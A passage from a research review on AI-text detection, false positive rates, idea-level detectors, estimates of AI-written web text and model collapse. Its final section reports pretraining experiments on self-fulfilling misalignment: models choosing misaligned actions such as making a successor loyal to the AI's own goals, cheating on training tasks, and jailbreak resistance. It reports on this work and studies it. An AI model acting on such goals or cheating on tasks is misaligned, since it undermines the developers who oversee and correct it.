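To measure false positives, Desai and colleagues ran detectors on 9,687 English texts that they trusted to be human-written. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one of them, and Pangram flagged none. With a single error, Carbon's true false positive rate could still be around 0.05%, but that is far below the rates that Park and colleagues found for most older detectors. Carbon catches 97% of the model text in the test and would flag human text that was indistinguishable from it just as often, so no more than about 0.05%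 of this human writing can be indistinguishable from that model text.

This is strong evidence that people and models still write differently, but it applies only to the people and periods in the sample. The texts came from a pool of 24 datasets, released between 2020 and 2026, which include peer reviews, student essays, news and fiction. A dataset's release date is only the latest possible date for its texts. One dataset is a collection of web pages released in 2020, so its text predates widespread chatbot use. Another comes from an experiment that compared researchers' ideas with a language model's, so the researchers wrote when capable models already existed. A single false positive rate for this mixture is weak evidence about people who have read chatbot prose for four years.

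The sample also excludes 2,002 of the 11,689 documents that the datasets label fully human, mainly because they are not in English and may have been machine-translated. Carbon labelled roughly 35 of the 11,689 (about 0.3%) as AI, so nearly all the documents it flagged were among those excluded. The exclusion is reasonable, since a machine-translated text is not human prose, but it leaves open how well Carbon handles other languages.

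Both detectors seem to have wrongly flagged few, if any, essays by English learners. The pool includes 657 of these essays, which the exclusions should not have affected. If all 657 were in the trusted sample, Carbon flagged at most one and Pangram none. But student essays differ from research manuscripts, so running both detectors on Wordvice's manuscripts from before 2023 would be a more direct test of the problem that Park and colleagues studied.

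A model might also recognise human text by its age. Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence in 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts. Dates can mislead because a model that rewrites an old document may keep them. On human documents that a model had rewritten or polished, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 35.4% when it cited a date. To test how much dates matter, Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026. Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Carbon each changed at most four of their verdicts on the prose, no more than when they judged the same text twice. Explicit dates therefore hardly matter, but a text's subject can still reveal its age, as in an article about the launch of the first iPhone.

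### What counts as AI text?

The high scores are for documents that a person or a model wrote from start to finish. When a model had rewritten or polished a human text, Carbon labelled it as AI 81% of the time. The other 19% may not all be mistakes, because Desai and colleagues count any text that has passed through a model as AI prose, and one dataset includes documents in which the model typically changed only 2% of the words. Pangram's makers call a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing, so the researchers did not score Pangram on these documents.

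Geng and Poibeau argued in 2025 that researchers have no agreed definition of "LLM-generated text" and usually test detectors on what models write in response to simple, direct prompts. They think much of the dispute over whether detection is possible is about how people will use and edit model output, more than about the technology. They also expect the gap between human and model text to narrow, but not close completely, as people learn from what they read.

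Their broader conclusion, that accurate detection is impossible in many practical cases, now looks too pessimistic for text that a model wrote in full, but their objection still holds for mixed text. If someone accepts a chatbot's corrections to two sentences of a report, a more accurate detector will not settle whether the report is "AI text". People who collect oversight data have to decide how much help they allow before they can interpret a detector's score.

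### Labelling recent text with another detector

Researchers need recent writing to test whether chatbots have already changed human prose enough to confuse detectors. Desai and colleagues tested two models on 200 stories, 50 of which were written by humans and published in the first half of October 2026. Opus 5.5 judged the prose correctly for 98.7% of the stories and GPT-6.1 Sol for 96.5%, slightly below their scores on the older fiction. These results are encouraging, but 50 human stories are too few to measure a rare error, and a magazine cannot always be sure who wrote what it prints. In May 2026, critics accused an author in the running for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Granta, which had published the story, investigated by asking Claude. The accusation led to no action, and the story won the prize.

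Desai and colleagues also collected 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces from November 10 and 11, 2026. They had no proof of who wrote the articles, so they used Pangram's classifications as labels, with 812 labeled human and 188 labeled AI. Carbon flagged four of the 812 (0.5%). This rate is much higher than one in 9,687, but it only measures how often Carbon's classification differs from Pangram's, so it is not really a false positive rate.

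Suppose people wrote 20 of the 188 articles that Pangram labeled AI, in a style that both detectors mistake for AI. Because of Pangram's label, these articles cannot count as false positives, and Carbon's measured false positive rate stays at 0.5%. If Carbon was also wrong about the four articles that it alone flagged, its true rate would be 24 out of 832, or 2.9%. But if models wrote those four articles and Pangram missed them, Carbon was right to flag them. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that the four may not be real false positives.

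The two detectors disagreed more often in the other direction. Carbon labelled as human about 41 of the 188 articles that Pangram labelled AI. If Carbon was right about all of them, Pangram wrongly flagged at least 41 of 853 human articles, or nearly 5%. Claude Fable 5.2 agreed with Pangram on all but about nine of the 188, so Carbon is probably wrong about most of the 41. But a third detector can't establish which labels are correct, since all three may make the same mistakes. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, which is another reason to get labels from an independent source.

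The same problem affects training. If a company updates its detector only with 2026 articles that the current version classifies as human, the training data will leave out the human writing that the current version wrongly flagged, and the new version might flag similar writing with even more confidence.

### Getting new human text

Ren and colleagues discussed the shortage with leading companies in the field and know of no solution except paying people to write and making sure they don't use a model. But people who are paid and supervised may write differently from how they do at home or at work. Recordings of unplanned conversation, like the podcasts Yakura and colleagues used, are more natural, but people don't write the way they speak.

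The amount of human text needed to test a detector depends on the purpose. As a rule of thumb, if a detector flags none of n independent human texts, its false positive rate is very likely below 3/n. A company would therefore need about 30,000 verified human texts to show that the rate on 2026 writing is below 0.01%. If each supervised essay cost a notional $50, the total would be $1.5 million, and the company would need new essays as writing changed. Large companies could afford this, but most academic researchers could not. A detector also needs separate tests for different genres, languages and groups of writers, because a low average rate can hide a high rate in a small group.

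A much smaller study could show whether there is a serious problem. If detectors flagged none of 300 supervised essays, the false-positive rate would probably be below 1%. Researchers could recruit 300 people who use chatbots every day and 300 who rarely do, have them write supervised essays on the same topics, and run several detectors on the results. The groups would have to be similar in age, education and first language. If detectors flagged the daily users more often, this would suggest that AI-like style had begun to make human writing look machine-made.

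## What shows when a person carries out a model's plan in their own words?

Supervising someone while they write an essay shows who chose the words but not who decided what to say, because the writer can memorise a chatbot's plan beforehand and follow it without a device. In 2015 two psychologists studied a more extreme case in which a program supplied every word and a person only spoke them.

### Speaking a program's lines

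In the late 1970s Stanley Milgram, the psychologist known for his obedience experiments, had people repeat words fed to them by a hidden partner. He once supplied the words for 11- and 12-year-old children while teachers interviewed them, and none of the teachers noticed. Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *A truly human interface*, replaced the hidden partner with a chatbot and called the result an echoborg. The speaker wore a concealed earpiece. In most of the experiments, a researcher in another room typed the participant's remarks into the chatbot and read its replies into a microphone for the speaker to repeat.

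In one study, 41 people each held typed conversations with a person and with the chatbot Cleverbot, knowing that one of the two was a machine. All 21 who read the replies as text correctly identified the person, as did 18 of the 20 who heard two women speak the replies. The difference was not significant. But those who heard a woman speak Cleverbot's replies rated Cleverbot as more human, at an average of 4.05 out of 10, compared with 2.14 among those who read them.

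Another 58 people had to decide whether their partner was producing a chatbot's words or only imitating a chatbot. The words always came from the chatbot Cleverbot. Of the 30 people who read them on a screen, 11 thought their partner was imitating a chatbot, compared with 22 of the 28 who heard them from a person.

In the last study, Corti and Gillespie told 41 people only that they would be talking to another participant. Afterwards, 14 of the 21 who had read the replies said they had been talking to a program, but only 3 of the 20 who had met the speaker did. Those who met the speaker noticed that the conversation was strange, but most of them attributed this to the speaker. Fifteen of the 20 suspected that the speaker was acting or following a script, and a few guessed that the study was about people with autism or a speech impairment. They also felt less comfortable than the people who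 read text and rated their partner no more human-like.

People who use oversight data can easily make the same assumption, since a record usually counts as human because a person submitted it. The chatbots of 2015 made people suspicious, but a current model's replies would give a listener much less reason to suspect a script, though these experiments can't show how much less. Cleverbot also drew on its past conversations with people online, so some of the words in these experiments probably came from people originally.

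### The "meat proxy"

People who relay a chatbot's answers in writing are now common enough to have a name, "meat proxies." Willison (2026), in *Don't be a meat proxy*, credits the term to a blog post that Niklas Gruhn published on August 3, 2026, and notes that Frank Allenby had used it in March. Carrigan, in *Don’t be a meat proxy for an LLM*, quotes Gruhn's complaint that when he asks colleagues a question or comments on their code, they send back a long answer copied from Claude. Gruhn objects that he could have asked Claude himself, more quickly and with control over what it was told.

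Allenby (2026), in *Meat-based LLM proxies*, describes people who feed whatever he writes to a model and send him its reply without mentioning the model. He finds it impossible to argue with them because "the human isn't doing the reasoning", and the model keeps finding support for the position its user already holds. One colleague is pleasant to talk to over coffee but sends messages full of company values and buzzwords.

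Gruhn's colleagues introduce the text with "Claude said", so anyone who collected their messages could label them correctly, as long as those words stayed in the record. Allenby's colleague includes no such label. Both kinds of message are still in the model's own words, so a good prose detector can usually catch them if the text is long enough.

Gruhn advises people to read the model's answer, understand it, check it, and then reply in their own words. He calls such a reply "a decent certificate" that they have done the other steps. This is sensible advice for colleagues, but for a data collector the reply is at best a sign that the person understood the content, which may still be the model's. Following this advice also removes the evidence that a prose detector relies on.

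### Fifty stories from a model's outlines

In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's plan leaves a detectable trace when a person carries it out in their own words. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write 500-word stories from one-line prompts, and turned each story into an outline of 8 to 12 plot points. Seventeen computer science graduate students and faculty members then wrote 50 stories from the outlines without seeing the model's text. They worked in person to make AI use less likely. Their instructions were to follow the outline as closely as possible, keep events in order, leave nothing out and add only minimal details. The researchers call the collection TwiceTold.

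The writers kept 94% of the outlines' content, and 91% of the matching points were in the original order. Their stories averaged 837 words, compared with 502 for the model's, and about a fifth of the writers' points were new.

A prose detector should class these stories as human, because people wrote every sentence. To find the model's contribution, Rajendhran and colleagues needed a detector that ignores wording. There is no large collection of texts labelled by who had the ideas, so they used labels for prose and took the prose away:

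1. They collected about a million English web documents of at least 500 words that Pangram had labelled entirely human or entirely AI. They assumed that the words and ideas of each document usually had the same source.
2. A language model reduced each document to an outline. Every item has a role, such as "rebuttal" or "evidence", and a short description of the content. An op-ed about government bonds, for example, became 17 items.
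3. A language model that had not been given the document reworded the outline, to remove phrases that might reveal the author.
4. The researchers trained a classifier, IdeaLens, to predict Pangram's label from the reworded outline.
5. They set its threshold so that it would flag 1% of 80,000 other documents that Pangram had labelled human.

Rewording the outlines of human documents seems to have removed the writers' style, since Pangram classed only 0.3% of the reworded text as human. IdeaLens could still identify from the outlines which documents people had written, so it must have been using something other than style.

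IdeaLens and Pangram differ in design and training data as well as input, so comparing them would not show that the outlines made the difference. The researchers therefore trained a second classifier, ProseLens, from the same language model and on the same documents and labels as IdeaLens, but gave it the full text. If the two disagree about a story, the reason must be that one received an outline and the other the full text.

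| Detector | Input | Model's original stories flagged | People's stories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| IdeaLens | Outline | 48 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| ProseLens | Full text | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Pangram 4 | Full text | 50 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| IdeaLens | Full text | 50 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

IdeaLens flagged 34 of the stories that people wrote (68%, with a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 79%). Pangram flagged 8%, probably because the outlines contained names that models often use, such as Mara and Bellweather. Names also contributed to IdeaLens's result, since replacing them with random ones lowered its average score from 79.8 to 69.4 out of 100. That average doesn't show how many of the 34 stories would still be flagged, because a story needs a score of about 86 to be flagged.

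The 16 stories that IdeaLens missed also mostly followed their outlines, but their writers had added events or details of an invented world, and 12 had elements of fantasy or speculative fiction. Some of these may not be errors, because more of the content was the writer's own. The last row of the table also suggests this, since IdeaLens flagged only three of the stories when given the full text instead of an outline. Rajendhran and colleagues suspect that the full text contains more of the writers' added details. An outline leaves out much of what a person contributes to a scene and keeps the plot points they were told to include. The 68% therefore measures how often the model's plan remains recognisable, and is weak evidence of how much of the finished story is the model's.

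### The reverse test

If IdeaLens responds to ideas, it should also pass text that a model wrote from a person's plan. To test this, the researchers had models write new versions of 237 human-written documents from increasingly detailed descriptions of them. For one blog post about a restaurant, the vaguest prompt was only a request for a dining and lifestyle post reviewing a restaurant visit, while the most detailed contained all 15 points of the original and included an instruction to add nothing.

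| What the model received | Flagged by IdeaLens | Flagged by ProseLens | Flagged by Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of document and broad subject | 94.9% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| The same, with genre, audience and tone | 91.1% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| The same, with the main themes | 86.1% | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| The same, with the order of the parts | 78.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Themes and full outline | 23.6% | 94.9% | 98.3% |
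| Full outline, with nothing to be added | 6.8% | 86.5% | 92.4% |

The share of texts that IdeaLens flags as AI drops most when the prompt first includes the content of each point. If someone gives a chatbot only a theme and a structure, IdeaLens usually classes the text as AI. When the plans came from documents that a model had written, IdeaLens flagged at least 96.6% of the new versions at every level of detail, so detailed instructions alone are not enough to change the classification.

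IdeaLens passed most of the documents that models wrote from people's outlines, so following an outline does not automatically lead to a flag. This partly answers the objection to TwiceTold that stories written to an outline may all be schematic, and that IdeaLens may flag them for that reason rather than because the outline came from AI. A better check would be to have the same 17 writers work from outlines of human stories. IdeaLens flagged only about 0.1% of the human stories in a separate collection of 1,345, but those authors, unlike the 17, were not computer scientists completing an assigned plot in an hour or two.

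### Frontier models as judges of ideas

Desai and colleagues tested general-purpose models as detectors, and the models varied widely in how often they recognised AI ideas in the TwiceTold stories. Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to AI in 98% of the stories, GPT-6.1 Sol in 72%, Claude Opus 5.5 in 64%, and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%.

Fable 5.2 and Argon both classed the prose of all these stories as human, so they differed only about the ideas. When a model had written the whole document, Argon attributed the ideas to AI 91% of the time. This suggests that human wording leads Argon to credit a person with the ideas too, although those documents differ from the TwiceTold stories in other ways. Fable 5.2 seems to judge the prose and the ideas separately. In one story, about a lantern and a firefly, the writer says the lantern never again "mistook greatness with size". Fable 5.2 took slips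 like this as evidence that a person wrote the prose, and cited stock choices and an explicit moral as evidence that the ideas came from AI.

A high detection rate is useful only if the model rarely mistakes human ideas for AI ideas. Fable 5.2 made no such mistakes on the fully human documents in the sample. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognised AI ideas in 58% of the TwiceTold stories, but it also wrongly attributed the ideas in 13.5% of the fully human documents to AI.

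Fable 5.2's impressive score does not independently confirm the original experiment, because both papers use the same stories and share several researchers. Fable 5.2 is unlikely to have learned the stories in pretraining, because its knowledge cutoff is June 2026 and TwiceTold came out in October.

### How far do these results extend?

TwiceTold is a small test in a single genre. It is also fairly easy, because the model had to make up the whole plot from a one-line prompt and the writers had to follow that plot closely. People who consult a chatbot at work often take some of its suggestions and ignore others, and a detector that can answer only "human" or "AI" can't correctly label that mix.

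The model's stories may also have been unusually recognisable. IdeaLens flagged 96% of the originals, but only 78.5% of the stories that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote from a different set of prompts, and about 51% of stories by Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. If IdeaLens misses half of a model's plans when the model writes the story, it will probably miss more when a person writes it. Retraining on newer models' text should help, as it does for prose detectors.

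The training labels are another weakness, because they describe prose rather than ideas. If someone wrote up a chatbot's plan in 2025 and posted it online, Pangram would probably have labelled it human, and IdeaLens would have learned to treat the plan as a person's. If a chatbot wrote up a person's detailed argument, IdeaLens would have learned to treat the argument as AI. Rajendhran and colleagues excluded documents that Pangram labelled as mixed, which should remove some of these cases, but they did not measure the effect of the remaining errors.

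IdeaLens can also recognise only content that resembles what models usually produce. The researchers examined its scores for individual outline points and found that it associates AI with details that could apply to almost anything, such as a speaker's "premium audio fidelity", and people with details that affect a conclusion, such as a camera whose battery hatch can't be opened on a tripod. It could therefore flag someone who thinks in generalities, or whose thinking has come to resemble a chatbot's, for ideas that are entirely their own.

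None of these experiments covers the shortest kinds of oversight data. IdeaLens was trained on documents of at least 500 words and is somewhat worse at detecting AI in shorter ones. A rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better, then clicks the one it picks, leaves no prose or outline to examine.

### What a certificate of human prose covers

Suppose a company buys 1,000 essays, and 200 of the writers follow a chatbot's plan but write every sentence themselves. If Pangram flagged 8% of those 200, as it did in TwiceTold, the company would remove 16. The other 184 would make up 18.7% of the remaining 984 essays, only slightly less than the original 20%. At IdeaLens's rate of 68%, the company would remove 136, and the other 64 would make up 7.4% of the remaining 864. This example ignores false positives and assumes that essays behave like the stories, but it shows that a prose detector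 can miss most essays with borrowed plans.

Whether that matters depends on how the company uses the essays. All 200 belong in a sample for measuring a prose detector's false positive rate, because people chose the words. They would be misleading in a study of which arguments people think of, or as examples of human judgement for training a model.

A person's sincerity doesn't show that the ideas are their own, either. In August 2026 Pangram labelled a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. "Of course I used AI," he said, and the editor Paul Gigot replied to critics that the piece was clearly Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. IdeaLens also attributed the ideas to AI, with a score of 98.3, though Rajendhran and colleagues stress that this is a prediction and not evidence of how he wrote it. Gigot and IdeaLens could both be right, because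 a person can sincerely agree with an argument that a model devised. Sincere agreement may be enough for a newspaper, but essayists who adopt the same model's argument are no more independent of one another than raters who consult the same model.

A date before ChatGPT's release rules out ChatGPT as the source of a text's ideas, but supervision can rule out a model's ideas only if it starts before the planning, for instance if writers learn the topic once they are in the room. For work done at home, chat logs and successive drafts would be better evidence than the finished text, if the writer hands over all of them.

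## What do models learn from a web that contains such text?

Web pages rarely come with chat logs or drafts, so estimates of how much of the web AI wrote have to rely on the finished text. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) made such an estimate for the US-based Pew Research Center in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*. They used pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the public web about once a month and supplies much of the text that developers use for pretraining. They drew 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, and ran all 490,000 through Open Pangram, a free detector by Pangram's makers. It flagged 10% of the July 2026 pages as written or substantially edited by AI.

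Many of those pages are older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after its release, the detector flagged 35%. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, and Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random subset of the web. Still, the overall share will probably keep rising for a while even if AI use stops growing, because new pages gradually replace old ones in the archive.

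Bestvater and colleagues also counted punctuation and phrases that models favour, in pages dated after ChatGPT's release:

| Uses per 10,000 words | First half of 2023 | Second half of 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.79 | 4.20 | 11.19 |
| Oxford commas | 34.04 | 42.57 | 55.51 |
| AI vocabulary ("delve", "tapestry" and 25 others) | 11.94 | 21.42 | 26.02 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.87 | 1.88 | 2.36 |

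Measuring from early 2023, they report that the vocabulary more than doubled and the "not just X" construction nearly tripled. That starting point is shaky because few pages from after ChatGPT's release can have been in the archive by then. Since the second half of 2023, use of the vocabulary has risen by only 21% and use of the construction by 26%, while em dashes have become 2.7 times as common. These counts include writing by people who have picked up words like "delve" as well as text from chatbots.

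### Counting AI pages when people's writing changes

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive and detector as Pew, plus a second detector for English, and found much more AI text. It estimates from 5.1 million pages that 24% of all pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. For pages entirely in English, the estimate is 32.8%, more than three times Pew's.

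One reason is that Pew reports the share of pages its detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues correct for the detectors' mistakes. If p is the true share of AI pages, then

observed share = p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate

The first term counts the AI pages that a detector catches, and the second counts the human pages it wrongly flags. Solving for p gives

p = (observed share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

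With the settings Visokay and colleagues chose, Open Pangram caught about 72.5% of fully AI-written English text in outside tests. In Pew's samples from before ChatGPT, it flagged about 1% of pages, presumably almost all by mistake. Correcting for these two rates raises Pew's 10% to 12.6%, which explains only a small part of the gap.

The rest of the difference probably comes from how the two groups prepared the pages. Pew gave the detector all the text on a page, which can include menus and notices. Visokay and colleagues extracted each page's main text and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters. Their set-up also flags pages more readily, since it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. For both estimates to be right about the same pages, Pew's detector would have to miss about 70% of the AI pages. That would be surprising, because Pangram's commercial detector agreed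 with it on 96% of the 62,370 pages Pew ran through both. However, two detectors from one company may miss the same pages.

Studies that count only new material find larger shares. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled pages from the Internet Archive and classed about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The marketing agency Graphite looked only at articles and found that about half of new ones were written mainly by AI, a share that has barely moved since January 2025, according to The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened*.

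All these estimates require some assumption about how often detectors misread today's human writing. Suppose AI wrote 30% of pages and a detector catches 97% of them. If it never misread a human page, it would flag 29.1% of all pages. But if people's writing has changed enough for the detector to misread 5% of human pages, it flags

0.30 × 0.97 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.326, or 32.6%

That error is modest in a single count, but it can distort a trend. If the false positive rate rose from 1% to 5% over two years while AI's share stayed at 30%, the flagged share would rise from 29.8% to 32.6%. Researchers would report growth in AI text when only human writing had changed. The error is also worse where AI text is rare. If the true share were 2%, a detector with the 5% false positive rate would flag 6.8% of pages.

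Visokay and colleagues partly allow for this. They estimate false positive rates from 30 snapshots made before 2022, let the rates shift once after that, and then hold them constant. They assume in advance that a rise from 4.5% to 7.2% would be an ordinary shift, one standard deviation in size. But people pick up and drop AI-like habits gradually, so a model with a single shift would count later drift in human writing towards AI-like style as more AI text.

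University websites suggest that the drift has been small so far, at least as measured by Pew's detector. It flagged only 1.03% of .edu pages in 2026, up from 0.57% in early 2021, so it can't be misclassifying much more than 1% of the human-written pages there. But many of those pages predate ChatGPT, and the error rate on recent ones could be several times higher.

### Do later models lose variety?

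How much AI text a model is trained on depends on which pages the developer chooses. Visokay and colleagues grouped websites by centrality, a measure of how many other sites link to them that gives more weight to links from well-linked sites. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least central group and 11.6% in the most central, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard. A developer who favours well-linked sites would therefore collect less AI text than the overall figure suggests.

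The best-known fear about this text is model collapse. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a die. Someone rolls a fair die ten times, never gets a 2, and then makes a new die that matches those ten rolls. The new die can never show a 2. Ten rolls of a fair die miss the 2 about 16% of the time, since (5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 0.16. More generally, M samples miss an outcome of probability q with probability (1 − q)^M. A fact that appears in one document in a million has a 37% chance of being absent from a million sampled documents. A model that learns only from a sample without the fact cannot recover it, so rare material disappears first.

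*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed a version of this in a language model. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's small OPT-125m on Wikipedia text, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models wrote more of the text that the first model would have given a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced, and they became worse at predicting real text. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly.

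Developers don't usually throw away their old data, and this affects whether errors build up. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained successive small language models on short children's stories. Errors grew with every generation when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the output to everything they already had.

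They explain the difference with a simple linear model. If new data replace old, each generation adds roughly the same amount of squared error, so ten generations add ten units. If data accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/i of the pool at generation i, and the squared error it adds shrinks to about 1/i² of a unit. The total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which reaches 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. A bigger dataset is not enough if all of it is synthetic. In that case each generation adds about 1/i of a unit, and the total, 2.9 after ten generations, keeps growing without limit, though slowly.

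This result is reassuring, but the experiment did not start from human text, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories. In a similar experiment with images of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but did not stop it, and the models still lost details such as glasses.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes, more pessimistically, that even a small fraction of synthetic data causes collapse as training sets become very large. Much of the dispute is about what "collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. A model whose errors level off has collapsed if the term means doing any worse than a model trained on real data alone, but not if it means errors that grow forever. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic versions mostly depend on unrealistic conditions, such as deleting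 all earlier data, though they take the loss of rare material seriously.

Results from ordinary pretraining on mixed data also point to gradual harm. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024) trained a small model on different mixtures of human and synthetic text. Its average score on a set of tasks fell from 33.6 with 25% synthetic text to 32.7 with synthetic text alone, and it became worse at predicting text as the synthetic share grew. Although the drop in the average was small, the loss could still be large on subjects that few people write about.

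The web also contains text from many models, which learn from one another. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of this kind. In its theory, a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing if that other model learned only from stable sources. Collapse spreads along chains that begin with models lacking a stable source. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) finds that differences between models reduce collapse. Popular chatbots may be too similar for this to help much on the real web, but the theory shows why one model training on its own output is a poor picture of what is happening there.

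Dolezal and colleagues tested whether web text itself was losing variety. On a measure of similarity in meaning, AI websites were 33% more alike than other websites, and their sentiment scores were about twice as positive. In months with more AI text, the websites in the whole sample tended to be more alike, but both quantities could have risen over time for separate reasons. They found no significant loss of stylistic variety, although 83% of the US adults they surveyed believed individual styles were disappearing.

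### Filtering leaves AI-shaped human text behind

A developer can run an AI-text detector over a corpus and delete the pages it flags. Suppose AI wrote 300 of 1,000 pages, and 100 of the 700 human pages closely follow a chatbot's ideas or style. A detector that catches 97% of the AI pages and never flags a human one would leave 9 AI pages and all 700 human pages. The 100 human pages that follow a chatbot would then make up 14% of the corpus, up from 10%. A stricter detector might remove those pages too, but the developer would lose anything their writers knew that the chatbot didn't.

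The harm depends on what each person took from the chatbot. Under the network theory, a plumber who uses "delve" when describing a difficult repair is still a stable source, because the facts come from the repair. Text that people wrote to a model's plan, like the TwiceTold stories, is harder to deal with because prose detectors rarely flag it.

If many people follow similar plans, human text could lose variety before any model is trained on it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite experiments in which AI help made individual people's work better or more novel, but made different people's work more alike. They say nobody has yet studied the complete loop, in which this more uniform human work is used to train the next model.

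### What a model learns about being an AI

Pretraining text also describes how AI systems behave. If a model is trained on thousands of stories in which AIs deceive people, it might predict deception when its prompt identifies it as an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on text from which a filter had removed documents that mentioned AI or portrayed intelligent machines negatively, about 9% of the pretraining data. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, including invented news reports, research papers and film plots. The AIs in one model's synthetic documents behaved badly, while those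 in the other's considered bad behaviour and decided against it.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered some of these scenarios but not a second set, which was based on textbooks. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any assistant training.

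| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples have a large effect and bad examples a small one, and only the effect of good examples extends to new situations. Choosing the misaligned option 51% of the time might show only that the model has no preference, since a model guessing between two options would choose it half the time. The filtered model provides better evidence that existing text about AI does some harm, although the filter removed so much text that it is hard to know which part of it was responsible.

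Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same assistant training, first on example conversations and then on preference data. When a prompt asked the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model pretrained with bad examples now also did better than the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that familiarity with bad behaviour may have made it easier to train away. But some of the harm lasted when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining.

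Adding good examples late in pretraining also worked well. After assistant training, models that had seen them throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time. Models that had seen about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, all in the last 1% of pretraining, chose it 15.2% of the time. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and they didn't go through the long reinforcement learning that leading companies now rely on. The good examples also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general.

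In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a model assess passages of text against a written set of values, in short comments written in an assistant's voice. They inserted each comment after the passage it assessed, in about 10% of pretraining documents. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text. Models with 3 billion parameters made less risky choices in moral dilemmas when the comments appeared throughout pretraining, but not when they appeared only at the end. Comments at the end still helped the models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass safety training.

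The two experiments gave different results on whether late additions are enough, but they also used different kinds of text and different tests. In the second, the advantage of starting early grew with model size. On risky choices, it rose from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in the larger one. Minder and colleagues also found that the benefit shrank if the later assistant training didn't match the character in the comments.

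Text of this kind can change what a model learns from its own conduct. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes research at Anthropic in which models misbehaved more widely after learning to cheat on their training tasks. Documents written like pretraining text eliminated the wider misbehaviour by breaking the association between cheating and being bad.

### How much performed text would it take?

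None of these experiments tested text written by people performing an AI persona. Language models wrote the documents used by Tice and colleagues and the comments used by Minder and colleagues. Filtering the corpus did remove text written by people, but the filter treated news, research and fiction about AI alike. Brach and colleagues came closest by training on Moltbook, but nobody knows how much of that text people wrote.

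There is probably too little such text to have a large effect on ordinary pretraining. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues note. The 1% share in Tice and colleagues' experiment would be 150 billion tokens of a corpus that size. The published Moltbook collection has about 2.4 million posts and comments, which at an average of 50 words each is about 120 million words, or 160 million tokens. Even if people had written every post, that would be about 0.001% of the corpus, or about 1/900 of the share in the experiment.

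The role-play sites contribute too little text to change what models learn from the web. If each of the 25 million visitors to Your AI Slop Bores Me had written one 50-word answer, and every answer were on the public web, those answers would make up about 0.01% of the corpus. The web contains far more text written by models, so a new model that learns an assistant's manner from the web will learn it mostly from other models.

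A small amount of such text could still matter if a developer used it late in training. Tice and colleagues added about 500 million tokens late in training, only three times the estimated size of the Moltbook collection. A company that fine-tuned an agent on Moltbook to teach it how agents talk to one another would give people's hoaxes much more weight than they have in a web crawl.

Another possible exception is a subject that few other documents cover. Human discussion of AI is plentiful, but before 2026 there were few long records of supposed AI agents talking among themselves. If someone asks a model to continue such a conversation, the model may draw heavily on Moltbook, including the manifestos that people wrote as a joke. No experiment has tested this. Tice and colleagues also leave open whether a fixed number of documents can shift a model's behaviour regardless of the corpus's size.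 If it can, the percentages above are less reassuring.

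## How much of the human judgement bought for training is still the person's own?

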